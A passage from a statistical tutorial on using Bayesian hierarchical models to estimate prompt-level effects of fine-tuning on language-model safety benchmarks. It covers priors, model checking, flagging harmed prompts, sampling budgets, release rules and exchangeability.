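The variance of the observed effects is about τ² + s², so subtracting s² from it gives an estimate of τ². If the true τ is 0.15 and each prompt has ten repeats, data from 500 prompts would narrow τ to between about 0.12 and 0.18. Data from 20 prompts would be compatible with any τ from zero to about 0.26, and the estimate would depend largely on the prior. Schmid and Yang likewise say that results tend to be most sensitive to the priors on variances, and that a good estimate of the variance between units requires a fairly large number of units.

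Schmid and Yang warn against a traditional prior, a gamma distribution for the inverse of the variance, which makes the computation easier but can carry more information than it appears to. They prefer a half-normal, or a uniform distribution up to some limit. Clinical researchers still use the traditional prior. *Individual Postprandial Glycemic Responses to Diet in n-of-1 Trials*, a series of trials on blood sugar after meals, adopted the equivalent inverse-gamma prior partly because it was computationally convenient.

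A prior that works for one kind of outcome can work badly for another. For the diet trials, Schmid and Yang gave the spread of effects a uniform prior from 0 to 1,000 points on a pain scale that runs from 34 to 78. On the log-odds scale, the same prior would put half its probability on spreads above 500. With a spread of 500, nearly every prompt would either always or never get an acceptable answer after fine-tuning.

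A prior can also be too narrow. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a guide to hierarchical models for AI evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, used a half-normal(0.1) prior for the spread between two domains, coding and reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on one and 84% on the other, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. The prior distorted the estimates little because the model had answered more than 1,200 questions in each domain. In a trial with twenty prompts and ten repeats, the same prior would keep σ_b close to 0.1 or below. The prompt with the 30-point loss would then have an estimated effect of about +0.03, almost exactly the group mean.

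A strong prior on average performance can also determine the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated two models that were equally good on two large tasks, while model B was 2.5 points better on a small one. A conventional analysis did not distinguish the models. A Bayesian analysis correctly favoured B, but its prior carried as much weight as 4,000 imaginary answers per task and was centred on 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B, so it already favoured B by 2.5 points. With the same 50% prior for both models, the estimated difference would have been about 0.1 points, with an interval that included zero.

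For a safety trial, the prior on m_b should be centred on zero so that it favours neither version. The analyst should also refit the model with the prior on σ_b half as wide, then twice as wide, and report which prompts' verdicts change.

### Fitting and checking the model

No simple formula gives the posterior of the full model. Software instead draws thousands of sets of values from it with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each draw contains one plausible value for every quantity, including all the baselines and effects. The probability that fine-tuning harmed a prompt is the share of draws in which its δ_i is negative. In brms, an R package that runs Stan, the model takes one line:

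`acceptable | trials(K) ~ arm + (arm | prompt)`

The `arm` term is the average effect, and `(arm | prompt)` gives each prompt its own baseline and its own effect, with a correlation between them. Using `(1 | prompt)` instead would let the baselines differ but give every prompt the same effect on the log-odds scale.

Small spreads can cause trouble for the sampling method. When σ_b is close to zero, all the b_i must lie very near their mean, and steps that suit the rest of the posterior are too long for this narrow region. Stan reports such failures as "divergent transitions". The first log-odds model in the baseball tutorial produced 87 of them. The remedy is to rewrite each effect as

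b_i = m_b + σ_b · z_i, where z_i ~ Normal(0, 1)

The model stays the same, but the software now samples z_i, whose scale doesn't depend on σ_b. In the tutorial, this change and smaller steps together raised the number of effectively independent draws for the spread from 236 to 3,634.

Analysts normally run four separate chains from different starting points and check that they agree. The usual measure, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* reports R̂ values of at most 1.01 and no divergent transitions. Passing these checks shows that the software has explored the posterior properly, but a badly chosen model can pass them too.

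Before the trial starts, the analyst can look for problems using simulated data. In a *prior predictive check*, the analyst draws values from the priors and simulates results from them. This would expose the problem with the uniform prior from 0 to 1,000, since nearly every simulated prompt would swing from one extreme to the other. The analyst can then simulate a trial with known effects, using the planned numbers of prompts and repeats, and fit the model to the result. If the model works, about 90% of its 90% intervals will contain the true δ_i. The analyst can also vary the number of repeats in the simulations to find how many answers the real trial needs.

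After the trial, the analyst can shuffle each prompt's answers between the two versions, as Xu and Wu did, and fit the model again. The shuffled data contain no effect of fine-tuning, so the estimate of σ_b should fall close to zero. If it doesn't, the model is counting noise as differences between prompts.

A *posterior predictive check* tests whether the fitted model could have produced the real data. The software generates a new set of results from each posterior draw, and the analyst compares some feature of these sets with the real results. For a safety trial, a useful feature is the number of prompts that lost at least five acceptable answers out of ten. If the real data contain 30 such prompts and the simulated sets almost never contain more than 10, large losses are more common than the model's bell curve predicts, and the model is shrinking its estimates of real harms towards zero.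 Another useful feature is the number of prompts with a perfect score from both versions.

This check is lenient because it tests the model on the data used to fit it. A stricter check fits the model to half of each prompt's answers and predicts the other half, much as the baseball tutorial used the first 45 attempts to predict the rest of the season.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that hierarchical models are still uncommon in AI evaluation. Those that exist mostly pool performance levels, estimating how often a model succeeds on each task or question and shrinking those rates towards a common average. The main example in *HiBayES* does this for coding and reasoning, although the framework could also include an effect for each prompt.

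Pooling levels can also help decide when an evaluation has collected enough answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a hierarchical model for this. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned repeats each, its stopping rule would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials with little change in the overall score. An evaluator could adapt the rule to a before-and-after trial, but would need to monitor the uncertainty of each δ_i, not only that of the average scores.

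Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, replace the single bell curve with a mixture of up to four distributions, which can represent a benchmark where most prompts almost always succeed and some almost always fail. They used five attempts per question to predict a model's results over sixty. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a direct calculation from the raw rates. Their mixture describes one fixed system, but applying the same idea to effects would allow for a fine-tuning run that doesn't change results on most prompts and makes them much worse on a few.

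A Bayesian analysis can estimate each prompt separately, without pooling. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives each question its own prior and calculates its posterior from that question's answers alone. With few repeats, these estimates have the same weakness as any other unpooled estimates.

Studies that compare several language models often include a baseline for each question but assume that the difference between models is the same on every question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions in this way. Adding question baselines to a statistical model that had included only subject categories reduced the standard error of a comparison from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points, because it accounted for differences in question difficulty. This kind of statistical model can't be used to find the questions on which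 a particular language model does unusually badly. Finding them would also require more than one answer per question.

A few studies do let effects vary. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, jointly analysed the results of two machine-learning programs on many data sets, which are analogous to prompts. This gave less estimation error than analysing each data set separately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices assigned to a language model with novices assigned to the internet, and partially pooled the effect across five tasks. The researchers used this model because it predicted left-out data better than the alternatives, but five tasks are too few to measure the spread of effects well.

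Assuming a constant effect can hide differences between models. *DEPART* (2026) tested language models in 54 languages to see whether they do worse in languages that their tokenizers split into more tokens. The relationship ran in opposite directions for different models, so a single common estimate was close to zero.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on ways of giving feedback to a coding model, has the statistical structure closest to a prompt-level safety trial. It repeated each task several times under each condition and gave every task its own baseline and treatment effect. According to the paper, an analysis without separate effects would treat repeated runs of one task as independent evidence about tasks in general. The usual log-odds model could not be estimated for whether the code was correct, so the study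 used a linear model of the probabilities instead. Tasks that always succeed or always fail often cause this problem because their log-odds estimates are infinite. Safety benchmarks contain many such prompts, but the priors in a Bayesian model keep their estimates finite.

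## Reading the fitted model: sign, share harmed and release decisions

The right way to summarize a fitted model's posterior draws depends on the question. The statistician Stephen Senn lists five questions that people ask of a set of N-of-1 trials:

| Question | Where to find the answer for a fine-tuning run |
|---|---|
| Was there any effect at all? | Shuffle each prompt's answers between the two versions and see whether the real changes are larger than the shuffled ones |
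| What was the average effect in these trials? | The mean of the tested prompts' δ_i in each draw |
| Was the effect the same for every unit? | The spread of effects, σ_b in log-odds or τ in percentage points |
| What was the effect for one unit? | The draws of that prompt's δ_i |
| What will the effect be in future use? | μ with its larger standard error, and the predicted effect for a new prompt |

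The calculations below continue the example used for shrinkage, with μ at 3 percentage points, τ at 15 points and prompts near a 50% chance of an acceptable answer. With 100 such prompts and ten repeats, the average effect has a standard error of 2.2 points for those 100 prompts and 2.7 points for the population they came from. The effect on a single new prompt is much harder to predict, because 95% of true effects lie between −26 and +32 points. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, argue that the choice of analysis should depend on its purpose. A simple paired test can show whether a treatment has any effect, but estimates for individual patients need a mixed model.

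### Whether the variation is real

Estimated effects differ between prompts even when the true effects are identical. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a case in which eight high schools each ran a randomized experiment on coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The estimated effects ranged from −3 to 28 points. The standard errors were between 9 and 18 points, so coaching could have had the same effect at every school. A Bayesian model moved all eight estimates to between 5 and 11 points.

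Cochran's Q is a simple test for real variation:

Q = sum over prompts of (d_i − d̄)² / s_i²

Here d_i is a prompt's observed effect, s_i is its standard error, and d̄ is the average effect, with more weight on the precise estimates. If all N true effects are equal, Q averages about N − 1. The eight schools data give a Q of 4.7, below the expected 7, so they show no sign of real differences. In the running example with 100 prompts and ten repeats, Q would exceed the usual 5% cut-off in about 84% of trials. With 20 prompts, that falls to 35%, so a small trial that finds no significant variation is weak evidence that the effects are equal.

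Q doesn't work when prompts have perfect scores, because their estimated standard errors are zero. An analyst can instead fit a model that gives every prompt the same effect in log-odds, simulate a thousand sets of results from it, and count how often the simulated changes vary as much as the real ones. The posterior for σ_b can't replace this test, because a half-normal prior gives no probability to a spread of exactly zero, so the interval for σ_b lies above zero whatever the data. The posterior probability that the spread is large enough to matter is more useful.

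Araujo and colleagues reject using such a test to choose between a model with separate effects and one with a common effect. An evaluator who wants estimates for individual prompts should keep the separate effects. If the effect hardly differs between prompts, the model will estimate a small spread and shrink the estimates strongly toward their average anyway.

### Which prompts got worse

*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) defines the *local false sign rate* as the probability of being wrong when forced to call an effect either positive or negative. This is closely related to the probability of harm. A prompt with a 72% probability of harm has a local false sign rate of 28%.

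Adding up the false sign rates of the prompts in a list gives the expected number of wrong signs. Suppose an evaluator reports five prompts as harmed, and their probabilities of harm are 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 80%. The expected number of wrong signs is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.39, or about 8% of the list. To flag as many prompts as possible at a given error rate, the evaluator should start with those that have the lowest false sign rates, as *Adaptive procedures for directional false discovery rate control* (2022) explains.

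A strict cut-off misses most of the harmed prompts. In the running example, 42% of the true effects are negative, but with ten repeats only about 0.25% of prompts reach a 95% probability of harm. With fifty repeats, 9% do. Lowering the cut-off to 80% flags about 5% of prompts at ten repeats, and about one in seven of those would have improved.

The traditional alternative is to test each prompt separately and then correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number, which guards against even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Xu and Wu used in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts. In Gelman and colleagues' example of a programme for premature babies at eight sites, uncorrected tests found an effect at seven sites, Benjamini–Hochberg at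 six and Bonferroni at five.

These corrections require stronger evidence but don't change the estimates, whereas partial pooling shrinks them. Gelman and colleagues simulated the eight schools with small true differences and compared every pair. Without correction, 7% of the comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the pooled model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. The simulation shows that pooling itself corrects for multiple comparisons, but it did not compare pooling with Benjamini–Hochberg.

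Separate tests assume nothing about how effects are distributed across prompts, whereas the model assumes a bell curve. If that assumption is badly wrong, the model's probabilities of harm will be wrong too. Running both analyses takes little effort, and a prompt that only one of them flags is worth sampling more. Neither the sign of an estimated effect nor a significant test result shows that a loss is large, so the evaluator should also report the probability of a loss above some stated size, such as 5 points.

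### Computing the share harmed

Counting the negative estimates gives the wrong share of prompts harmed, whether the estimates are raw or shrunken, and the error is worst for large losses. For the running example with ten repeats:

| | Standard deviation | Share below zero | Share worse than −20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 15 points | 42% | 6.3% |
| Raw estimates | 27 points | 46% | 20% |
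| Shrunken estimates | 8 points | 36% | 0.3% |

Raw estimates vary more than the true effects because they include chance error, while shrunken estimates vary less than the true effects. Miratrix, in *Plotting distributions of site-level impact estimates*, found this pattern in a simulated trial at 100 sites, where the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.19, the raw estimates 0.34 and the shrunken estimates 0.13.

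The best estimates for individual prompts give a poor picture of the group. The earlier prompt with an observed loss of 30 points has a shrunken estimate of −7 points, so a count of estimated losses above 20 points leaves it out. But it still has a 15% posterior probability of having lost more than 20 points. Among ten such prompts, one or two probably lost that much, though the data don't show which.

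Lee, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials*, explain that the best estimate of the share of units below a threshold is the average of all the units' posterior probabilities of being below it. With posterior draws, the analyst calculates the share of prompts below −20 points in each draw. The average of these shares is the estimate, and the middle 95% of them gives an interval.

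The draws also reflect the uncertainty about τ, which matters even with 500 prompts and ten repeats. The share of prompts that lost more than 20 points is 3% if τ is 12 points and 10% if it is 18. Some fitting methods provide no joint draws. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) instead draws 5,000 values for each site from a normal approximation, but this treats the estimated spread as exact.

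All of this depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. *Estimating Treatment Effect Distributions in Multi-Site Trials* (2016) warns that wrongly assuming normality can give poor estimates of the proportion of sites with a negative effect. In a second simulation, Miratrix made every true effect positive, most of them small and a few large. Many of the raw estimates were still negative, and none of the methods recovered the true shape.

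Skewness can reveal some of these cases. The benchmark with 40 losses and the one with four large gains had the same μ and τ, but the skewness of their effects is −0.4 and 4.7, respectively. Estimation error would blur this difference in the raw estimates. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024) offers a version of the underlying statistic that corrects for this error.

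### Percentage points and log-odds

If fine-tuning lowers every prompt's log-odds by 0.5, the losses in percentage points are very different:

| Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| 99% | 98.4% | −0.6 points |

The effect was therefore the same for every prompt in log-odds but not in percentage points. The share of prompts with a negative effect is the same on both scales, but the share that lost more than 20 percentage points depends on where the prompts started. A prompt that started at 10%, for example, can't lose more than 10 points.

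The average effect can also be positive on one scale and negative on another. Suppose one prompt rises from 50% to 60% and another falls from 99% to 96%. The average change is +3.5 percentage points, but −0.5 in log-odds. A change in percentage points shows how many more conversations go well, so it is the better default. When bad answers are dangerous, the evaluator should also report the failure rate, because a fall from 99% to 96% makes failures four times as common.

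### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

An evaluator who can afford 10,000 answers could ask 5,000 prompts once per version or 25 prompts 200 times. For the running example, the choices compare as follows:

| Repeats per version | Prompts | Standard error of μ | Standard error of τ | Prompts with at least 95% probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.0 points | cannot be estimated | 0% |
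| 10 | 500 | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 0.2% |
| 20 | 250 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 2% |
| 50 | 100 | 1.8 points | 1.5 points | 9% |
| 200 | 25 | 3.2 points | 2.4 points | 22% |

Using more prompts is best for estimating the average effect. Estimating the spread of effects also requires repeats to separate real differences from noise. The best number of repeats makes each prompt's noise variance s² equal to τ², which takes about 22 repeats per prompt here. Finding the sign of the effect on a particular prompt takes many more. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in trials across several sites, where adding sites without adding participants gives less information about each site but can make the estimate of the average more precise.

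Studies of ordinary benchmark scores tend to find that repeating each question adds little precision. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 coding problems five times each under two different prompts. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval for the typical model's score by only 14%, because about 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to differences between questions.

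This advice doesn't apply to a before-and-after trial. When both versions answer the same prompts, differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out, leaving mostly differences in effect. In the running example, going from one repeat to unlimited repeats on the same prompts would narrow the interval for μ by 79%. The gain would be smaller on a benchmark where most prompts always get the same result.

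Good prompts also cost money to write and check. Adapting a formula from Zhou and colleagues, the best number of repeats for estimating μ is

K = √( (v / τ²) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one answer from each version) )

where v is the noise variance with a single repeat, about 0.5 for prompts near 50%. If a new prompt costs as much as ten pairs of answers, the formula gives about 15 repeats.

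An evaluator who wants an average, a spread and a list of harmed prompts can sample in two rounds. After ten repeats on each of 500 prompts, the evaluator would flag about 27 that have at least an 80% probability of harm. Running 200 more repeats on each of those would take about as many samples as the first round. The flagged prompts' raw first-round losses will be exaggerated, because the prompts were selected partly for bad luck in that round. The evaluator should therefore fit the model to both rounds together, or estimate those losses from the second round alone.

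### Failures too rare to observe

Repeating a prompt gives little information about rare failures. If 50 answers contain no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is still about 6%. In general, when no failures are seen, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean answers, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A trial can therefore miss a large relative change. If fine-tuning raises a failure rate from 0.1% to 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 answers from the new version contain no failures.

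Pooling helps less than it seems to. If 100 prompts each produce 50 answers without a failure, the average failure rate is probably below 0.06%. But a single prompt with a failure rate of 6% would produce an average of 0.06% even if the other 99 never failed. The model will shrink that prompt's estimate towards the others because its 50 answers were also free of failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to whole benchmarks. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. But it hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. Kaur recommends more discriminating tests rather than larger benchmarks. Suppose an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would then be as strong evidence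 that a model is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for the lower of those two rates. These success rates are illustrative, and calculating the real ones would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

Stopping early is also risky when failures are rare. Pilditch's stopping rule guards against this by treating the uncertainty interval as five times its actual width whenever the measured rate falls below 1%. In a safety trial, the measured rate should be the rate of harmful answers.

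### From estimates to a release decision

A developer can combine the effects into one number by weighting each prompt:

net benefit = sum over prompts of (frequency × severity × δ_i)

Frequency is the share of real requests that the prompt represents, and severity is how much harm a bad answer does. Suppose 10% of requests are harmless but sound dangerous, and fine-tuning lowers their scores by 6 points. Another 1% are truly dangerous, and fine-tuning raises their scores by 5 points. If a bad answer to a dangerous request is 100 times as harmful as a needless refusal, the net benefit is 0.050 − 0.006 = +0.044. If it is only 12 times as harmful, the net benefit is zero, so the decision depends heavily on this ratio.

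A weighted sum lets many small gains compensate for a serious loss, so a release rule also needs limits. One possible rule is to release the new version only if

1. the net benefit is positive in at least 95% of the draws;
2. no prompt in a severe category has more than a 50% probability of having lost over 5 points;
3. the estimated share of prompts that lost over 20 points is below 2%.

The developer should fix these numbers before sampling. The 50% in the limit on severe losses sets the burden of proof, because a release is blocked only when such a loss is more likely than not. Lowering it to 5% would require evidence that no such loss occurred. In the running example, even a prompt with no data has a 30% probability of having lost over 5 points. Ruling out that loss for a prompt with a failure rate near 50% would take about 540 repeats, even if the observed effect were zero. A prompt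 that the new version always handles well needs far fewer, since 59 answers without a failure limit the failure rate to 5%.

If a version fails the rule, the developer can use the pattern of losses to choose a fix. When losses occur across a whole kind of request, the training data is the likely cause. The developer could retrain with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, which reduced needless refusals in the *STAR-1* experiments. A few isolated losses may need only a narrower fix, such as a change to the system prompt. Either fix creates a new version that needs its own trial. That trial should include new prompts of the affected kind, because the repaired model may handle only the examples the developer used to repair it.

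### Whether single prompts matter

The rule has thresholds so that one small loss does not block a release. A sceptic might argue that none of this detail matters, because no user is likely to send the exact wording of a benchmark prompt, every update makes some prompts worse, and a developer who investigated each one would never release anything. This is a good argument for having the thresholds.

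But a prompt usually stands for a kind of request. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 on TUG-K, a 26-question physics test about graphs. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 84%, but accuracy on one question fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answer choices. The same problem could affect any question of that form. Cacioli likewise found that gains and losses differed between subjects by more than chance would explain.

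Developers have missed similar problems by watching averages. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. He said the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases in the long tail where usage was much higher. This example concerns usage rather than the quality of answers.

The evaluator can test whether a particular loss matters by writing ten paraphrases of the prompt and running the trial on each. Few users will encounter a loss that appears only with the original wording. If the loss appears with most of the paraphrases, the new version has become worse at a kind of request that users may send.

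## When prompts are not exchangeable

Partial pooling helps only if the other prompts are a fair guide to the one being estimated. Exchangeability is the formal version of this condition. Benchmarks can violate it by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones, repeating one request in many wordings, or favouring prompts that an earlier model failed on.

### The definition

The effects of fine-tuning on N prompts are exchangeable if reordering the labels leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged:

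p(δ_1, δ_2, …, δ_N) = p(δ_π(1), δ_π(2), …, δ_π(N)) for every reordering π

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea of exchangeability in the 1930s. Before seeing any answers, an analyst who judges the prompts exchangeable would accept the same bets on prompt 7 as on prompt 212, and the same bets on any pair of prompts as on any other pair.

Exchangeable effects are not independent. Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that assuming independence would mean learning nothing about the next observation from the earlier ones. If an analyst judged the effects independent, 99 losses in a row would leave the forecast for the hundredth prompt unchanged, and there would be no reason to pool. De Finetti proved that if a sequence of exchangeable quantities could continue without limit, the quantities behave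 as if someone had first drawn a distribution at random and then drawn each quantity independently from it. The mixed model has this form, but it also assumes that the distribution is a bell curve with unknown mean and spread, which the theorem doesn't imply.

Two prompts can have very different effects and still be exchangeable if nobody can tell beforehand which prompt has which effect. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to an exchangeable model of schools because records showed that schools differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, agrees that such records matter but says Kempthorne was wrong to think "exchangeable" meant "identical".

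The judgement therefore depends on what the analyst knows. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) gives the example of a set of headaches, some in the morning and some in the evening. Someone could reasonably treat them as exchangeable until they learned which were which. Similarly, an analyst who sees only prompt numbers might treat a list of test results as exchangeable, but an evaluator who can read the prompts and tell the harmful from the harmless could not.

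### Exchangeability within groups

In *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, Bernardo (1996) considers a drug trial that includes several doses, both sexes and several ethnic groups. He would not treat all the patients as exchangeable, but would often treat those with the same dose, sex and ethnic group as exchangeable. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability. In *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Rebaudo, Lin and Müller (2021) describe two extremes on either side of it, which are ignoring the groups and analysing each group as if it were unrelated to the others.

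Bernardo's model lies between these extremes because it treats the group averages as exchangeable too, so each group's estimate shrinks towards the overall average. This is useful for a benchmark with a dozen categories of harm and few prompts in each. It is less useful when the two groups are harmful and harmless prompts, since the evaluator expects their averages to differ and two groups give little information about how much group averages vary.

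The right grouping also depends on the new case to which the results will apply. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, illustrate this with an example of 80 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated. But among men and women separately, the recovery rate was 10 points higher without the treatment. A new patient would therefore do better without the treatment, which looked better overall because most of the patients who received it were men, and men recovered more often whether or not they were treated.

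Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to two varieties of a plant, with height in place of sex. The white variety has the better overall yield but does worse among both tall plants and short ones. Here a farmer should go by the overall figure and plant the white variety, because a plant's variety can affect its height, whereas a treatment can't change a patient's sex.

A trial in which both versions answer every prompt can't produce such a reversal, because the two arms contain the same prompts. But groups should still depend on facts that fine-tuning can't change, such as a prompt's topic, its source or the old version's success rate. Sorting prompts by whether the new version refused them, or by the length of its answers, would be like sorting the plants by height. In *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020) report the computer scientist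 Judea Pearl's objection that probability theory alone is not enough for causal reasoning. Choosing the groups does take causal knowledge, namely that training changes the answers and not the prompts.

When a trial includes several checkpoints, each result belongs to both a prompt and a checkpoint, so the results form a table with prompts as rows and checkpoints as columns. Rebaudo and colleagues call such a table *separately exchangeable* if reordering its rows and columns independently doesn't change its distribution. A model built on this idea accounts for the same prompt appearing under every checkpoint.

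### One bell curve for two groups

Suppose a benchmark has 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound harmful. Fine-tuning raises the chance of an acceptable answer by 0.10 on average for the harmful requests and lowers it by 0.30 for the harmless ones. Within each group, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05. A drop of 0.30 is realistic, since needless refusals on XSTest rose by more than 30 points in both safety-tuned models that Fu and colleagues tested.

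An analyst who treats all 1,000 prompts as exchangeable would find

μ = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.30) = 0.06

τ² = 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.40² = 0.0169, so τ = 0.13

The first term of τ² is the variation inside the groups, and the second comes from the gap of 0.40 between them. With ten repeats and a noise variance s² of 0.05, the weight on a prompt's own data is w = 0.0169 / 0.0669 = 0.25. A harmless prompt with a typical observed loss of 0.30 gets the estimate

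0.06 + 0.25 × (−0.30 − 0.06) = −0.03

If each group has its own mean, the weight on the prompt's own data falls to 0.0025 / 0.0525 = 0.05. The estimate is pulled more strongly towards the mean, but this is now the group's mean of −0.30, so the estimate stays at −0.30.

| | One bell curve | Separate group means |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for a typical harmless prompt, 10 repeats | −0.03 | −0.30 |
| Probability that fine-tuning harmed it | 61% | over 99% |
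| Estimate for the same prompt, 50 repeats | −0.17 | −0.30 |

Group means also correct errors in the other direction. About 36 of the 900 harmful prompts would show a loss of 30 points or more by chance alone. A model with a single bell curve can't distinguish them from harmless prompts with the same results. The model with group means estimates a gain of 8 points for a harmful prompt with an observed loss of 30 points.

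The single bell curve also misrepresents the benchmark as a whole. It implies that fine-tuning harmed 32% of the prompts, but only 2% by more than 20 points. The true figures are 12% and 10%, so the curve overstates the number of losses and misses most of the large ones.

*Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* defends pooling on the grounds that unrelated effects will probably differ a lot, so the model will estimate a large spread and shrink them little. Here, the gap between the groups raises τ from 0.05 to 0.13, but the standard error of a single prompt with ten repeats is 0.22, so most of the weight still falls on the wrong average.

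In brms, the model with group means is

`acceptable | trials(K) ~ arm * group + (arm | gr(prompt, by = group))`

The term `arm * group` gives each group its own average baseline and effect, and `by = group` gives each group its own spreads and correlation.

### Paraphrases and templates

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If fine-tuning causes the model to refuse one question about kitchen knives, it will probably refuse nine rewordings of that question too, so the ten results contain less information than results from ten unrelated prompts. The usual correction is the *design effect*:

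design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and r is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of independent prompts. Kaur calculates that with a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25. A benchmark of 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts in the first case and 153 in the second.

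In a before-and-after trial, r is the correlation between the observed *effects*. Equal difficulty among paraphrases doesn't matter if fine-tuning affects each one differently. Suppose 500 prompts come from 50 templates, τ is 0.15, and prompts from the same template share half of the variance in true effects.

| Repeats | Correlation r | Design effect | Standard error of μ, ignoring templates | Correct standard error |
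|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 0.35 | 4.1 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

Collecting five times as many answers barely reduces the correct standard error, because the differences between templates remain. Adding new templates would reduce it more. The term `(arm | template/prompt)` represents this structure in the model by giving each template its own effect and letting each prompt deviate from it.

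Repeated answers to a single prompt also form a family, and mixing up prompts and answers can make a published figure hard to interpret. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful answer on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. So 1.2% of prompts drew a harmful answer, but the share of answers that were harmful, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from the card.

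#### Finding the families automatically

Many benchmarks don't record which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer it from the text:

1. A small language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
2. The software draws a plausible number of clusters from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
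3. A standard clustering algorithm merges the most similar prompts until that number of clusters remains.
4. The model assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, and estimates it from their combined results.
5. The software repeats this 10,000 times, gives more weight to the clusterings that explain the results better, and averages the clusters' success rates with equal weight for each cluster.

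Llewellyn and colleagues first looked for clusters in 15 sets of prompts from well-known benchmarks. They used the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and approaches 1 for tight clusters. All 15 sets scored above 0.6. Such a score is easy to reach, because the statistic compares the prompts with points spread evenly over the whole space, and ordinary text is never spread that evenly. The statistic also does not measure whether similar prompts get similar results.

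The better evidence comes from predicting results for held-out prompts. On four sets of attack prompts, modeling the clusters reduced the average error by 4% to 73% compared with ignoring them. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The sets had only 36 to 64 prompts each. The two models tested, Pythia and Mamba, are old and have 2.8 billion weights each, so the size of the correction could be quite different for a current model.

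The method can also change a comparison between models. On one set of attacks, the raw success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, but after clustering they were 26% and 24%. Part of this change comes from weighting clusters equally, so a template with twenty variants counts no more than a single unusual prompt. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mix of requests the score should represent.

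Step 4 is unsuitable for a trial meant to detect individual losses, because it rules out differences within a cluster. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing it in future work. An evaluator could use the clusters in place of templates in the brms term above, so that each prompt still has its own effect.

### Prompts that an earlier model failed

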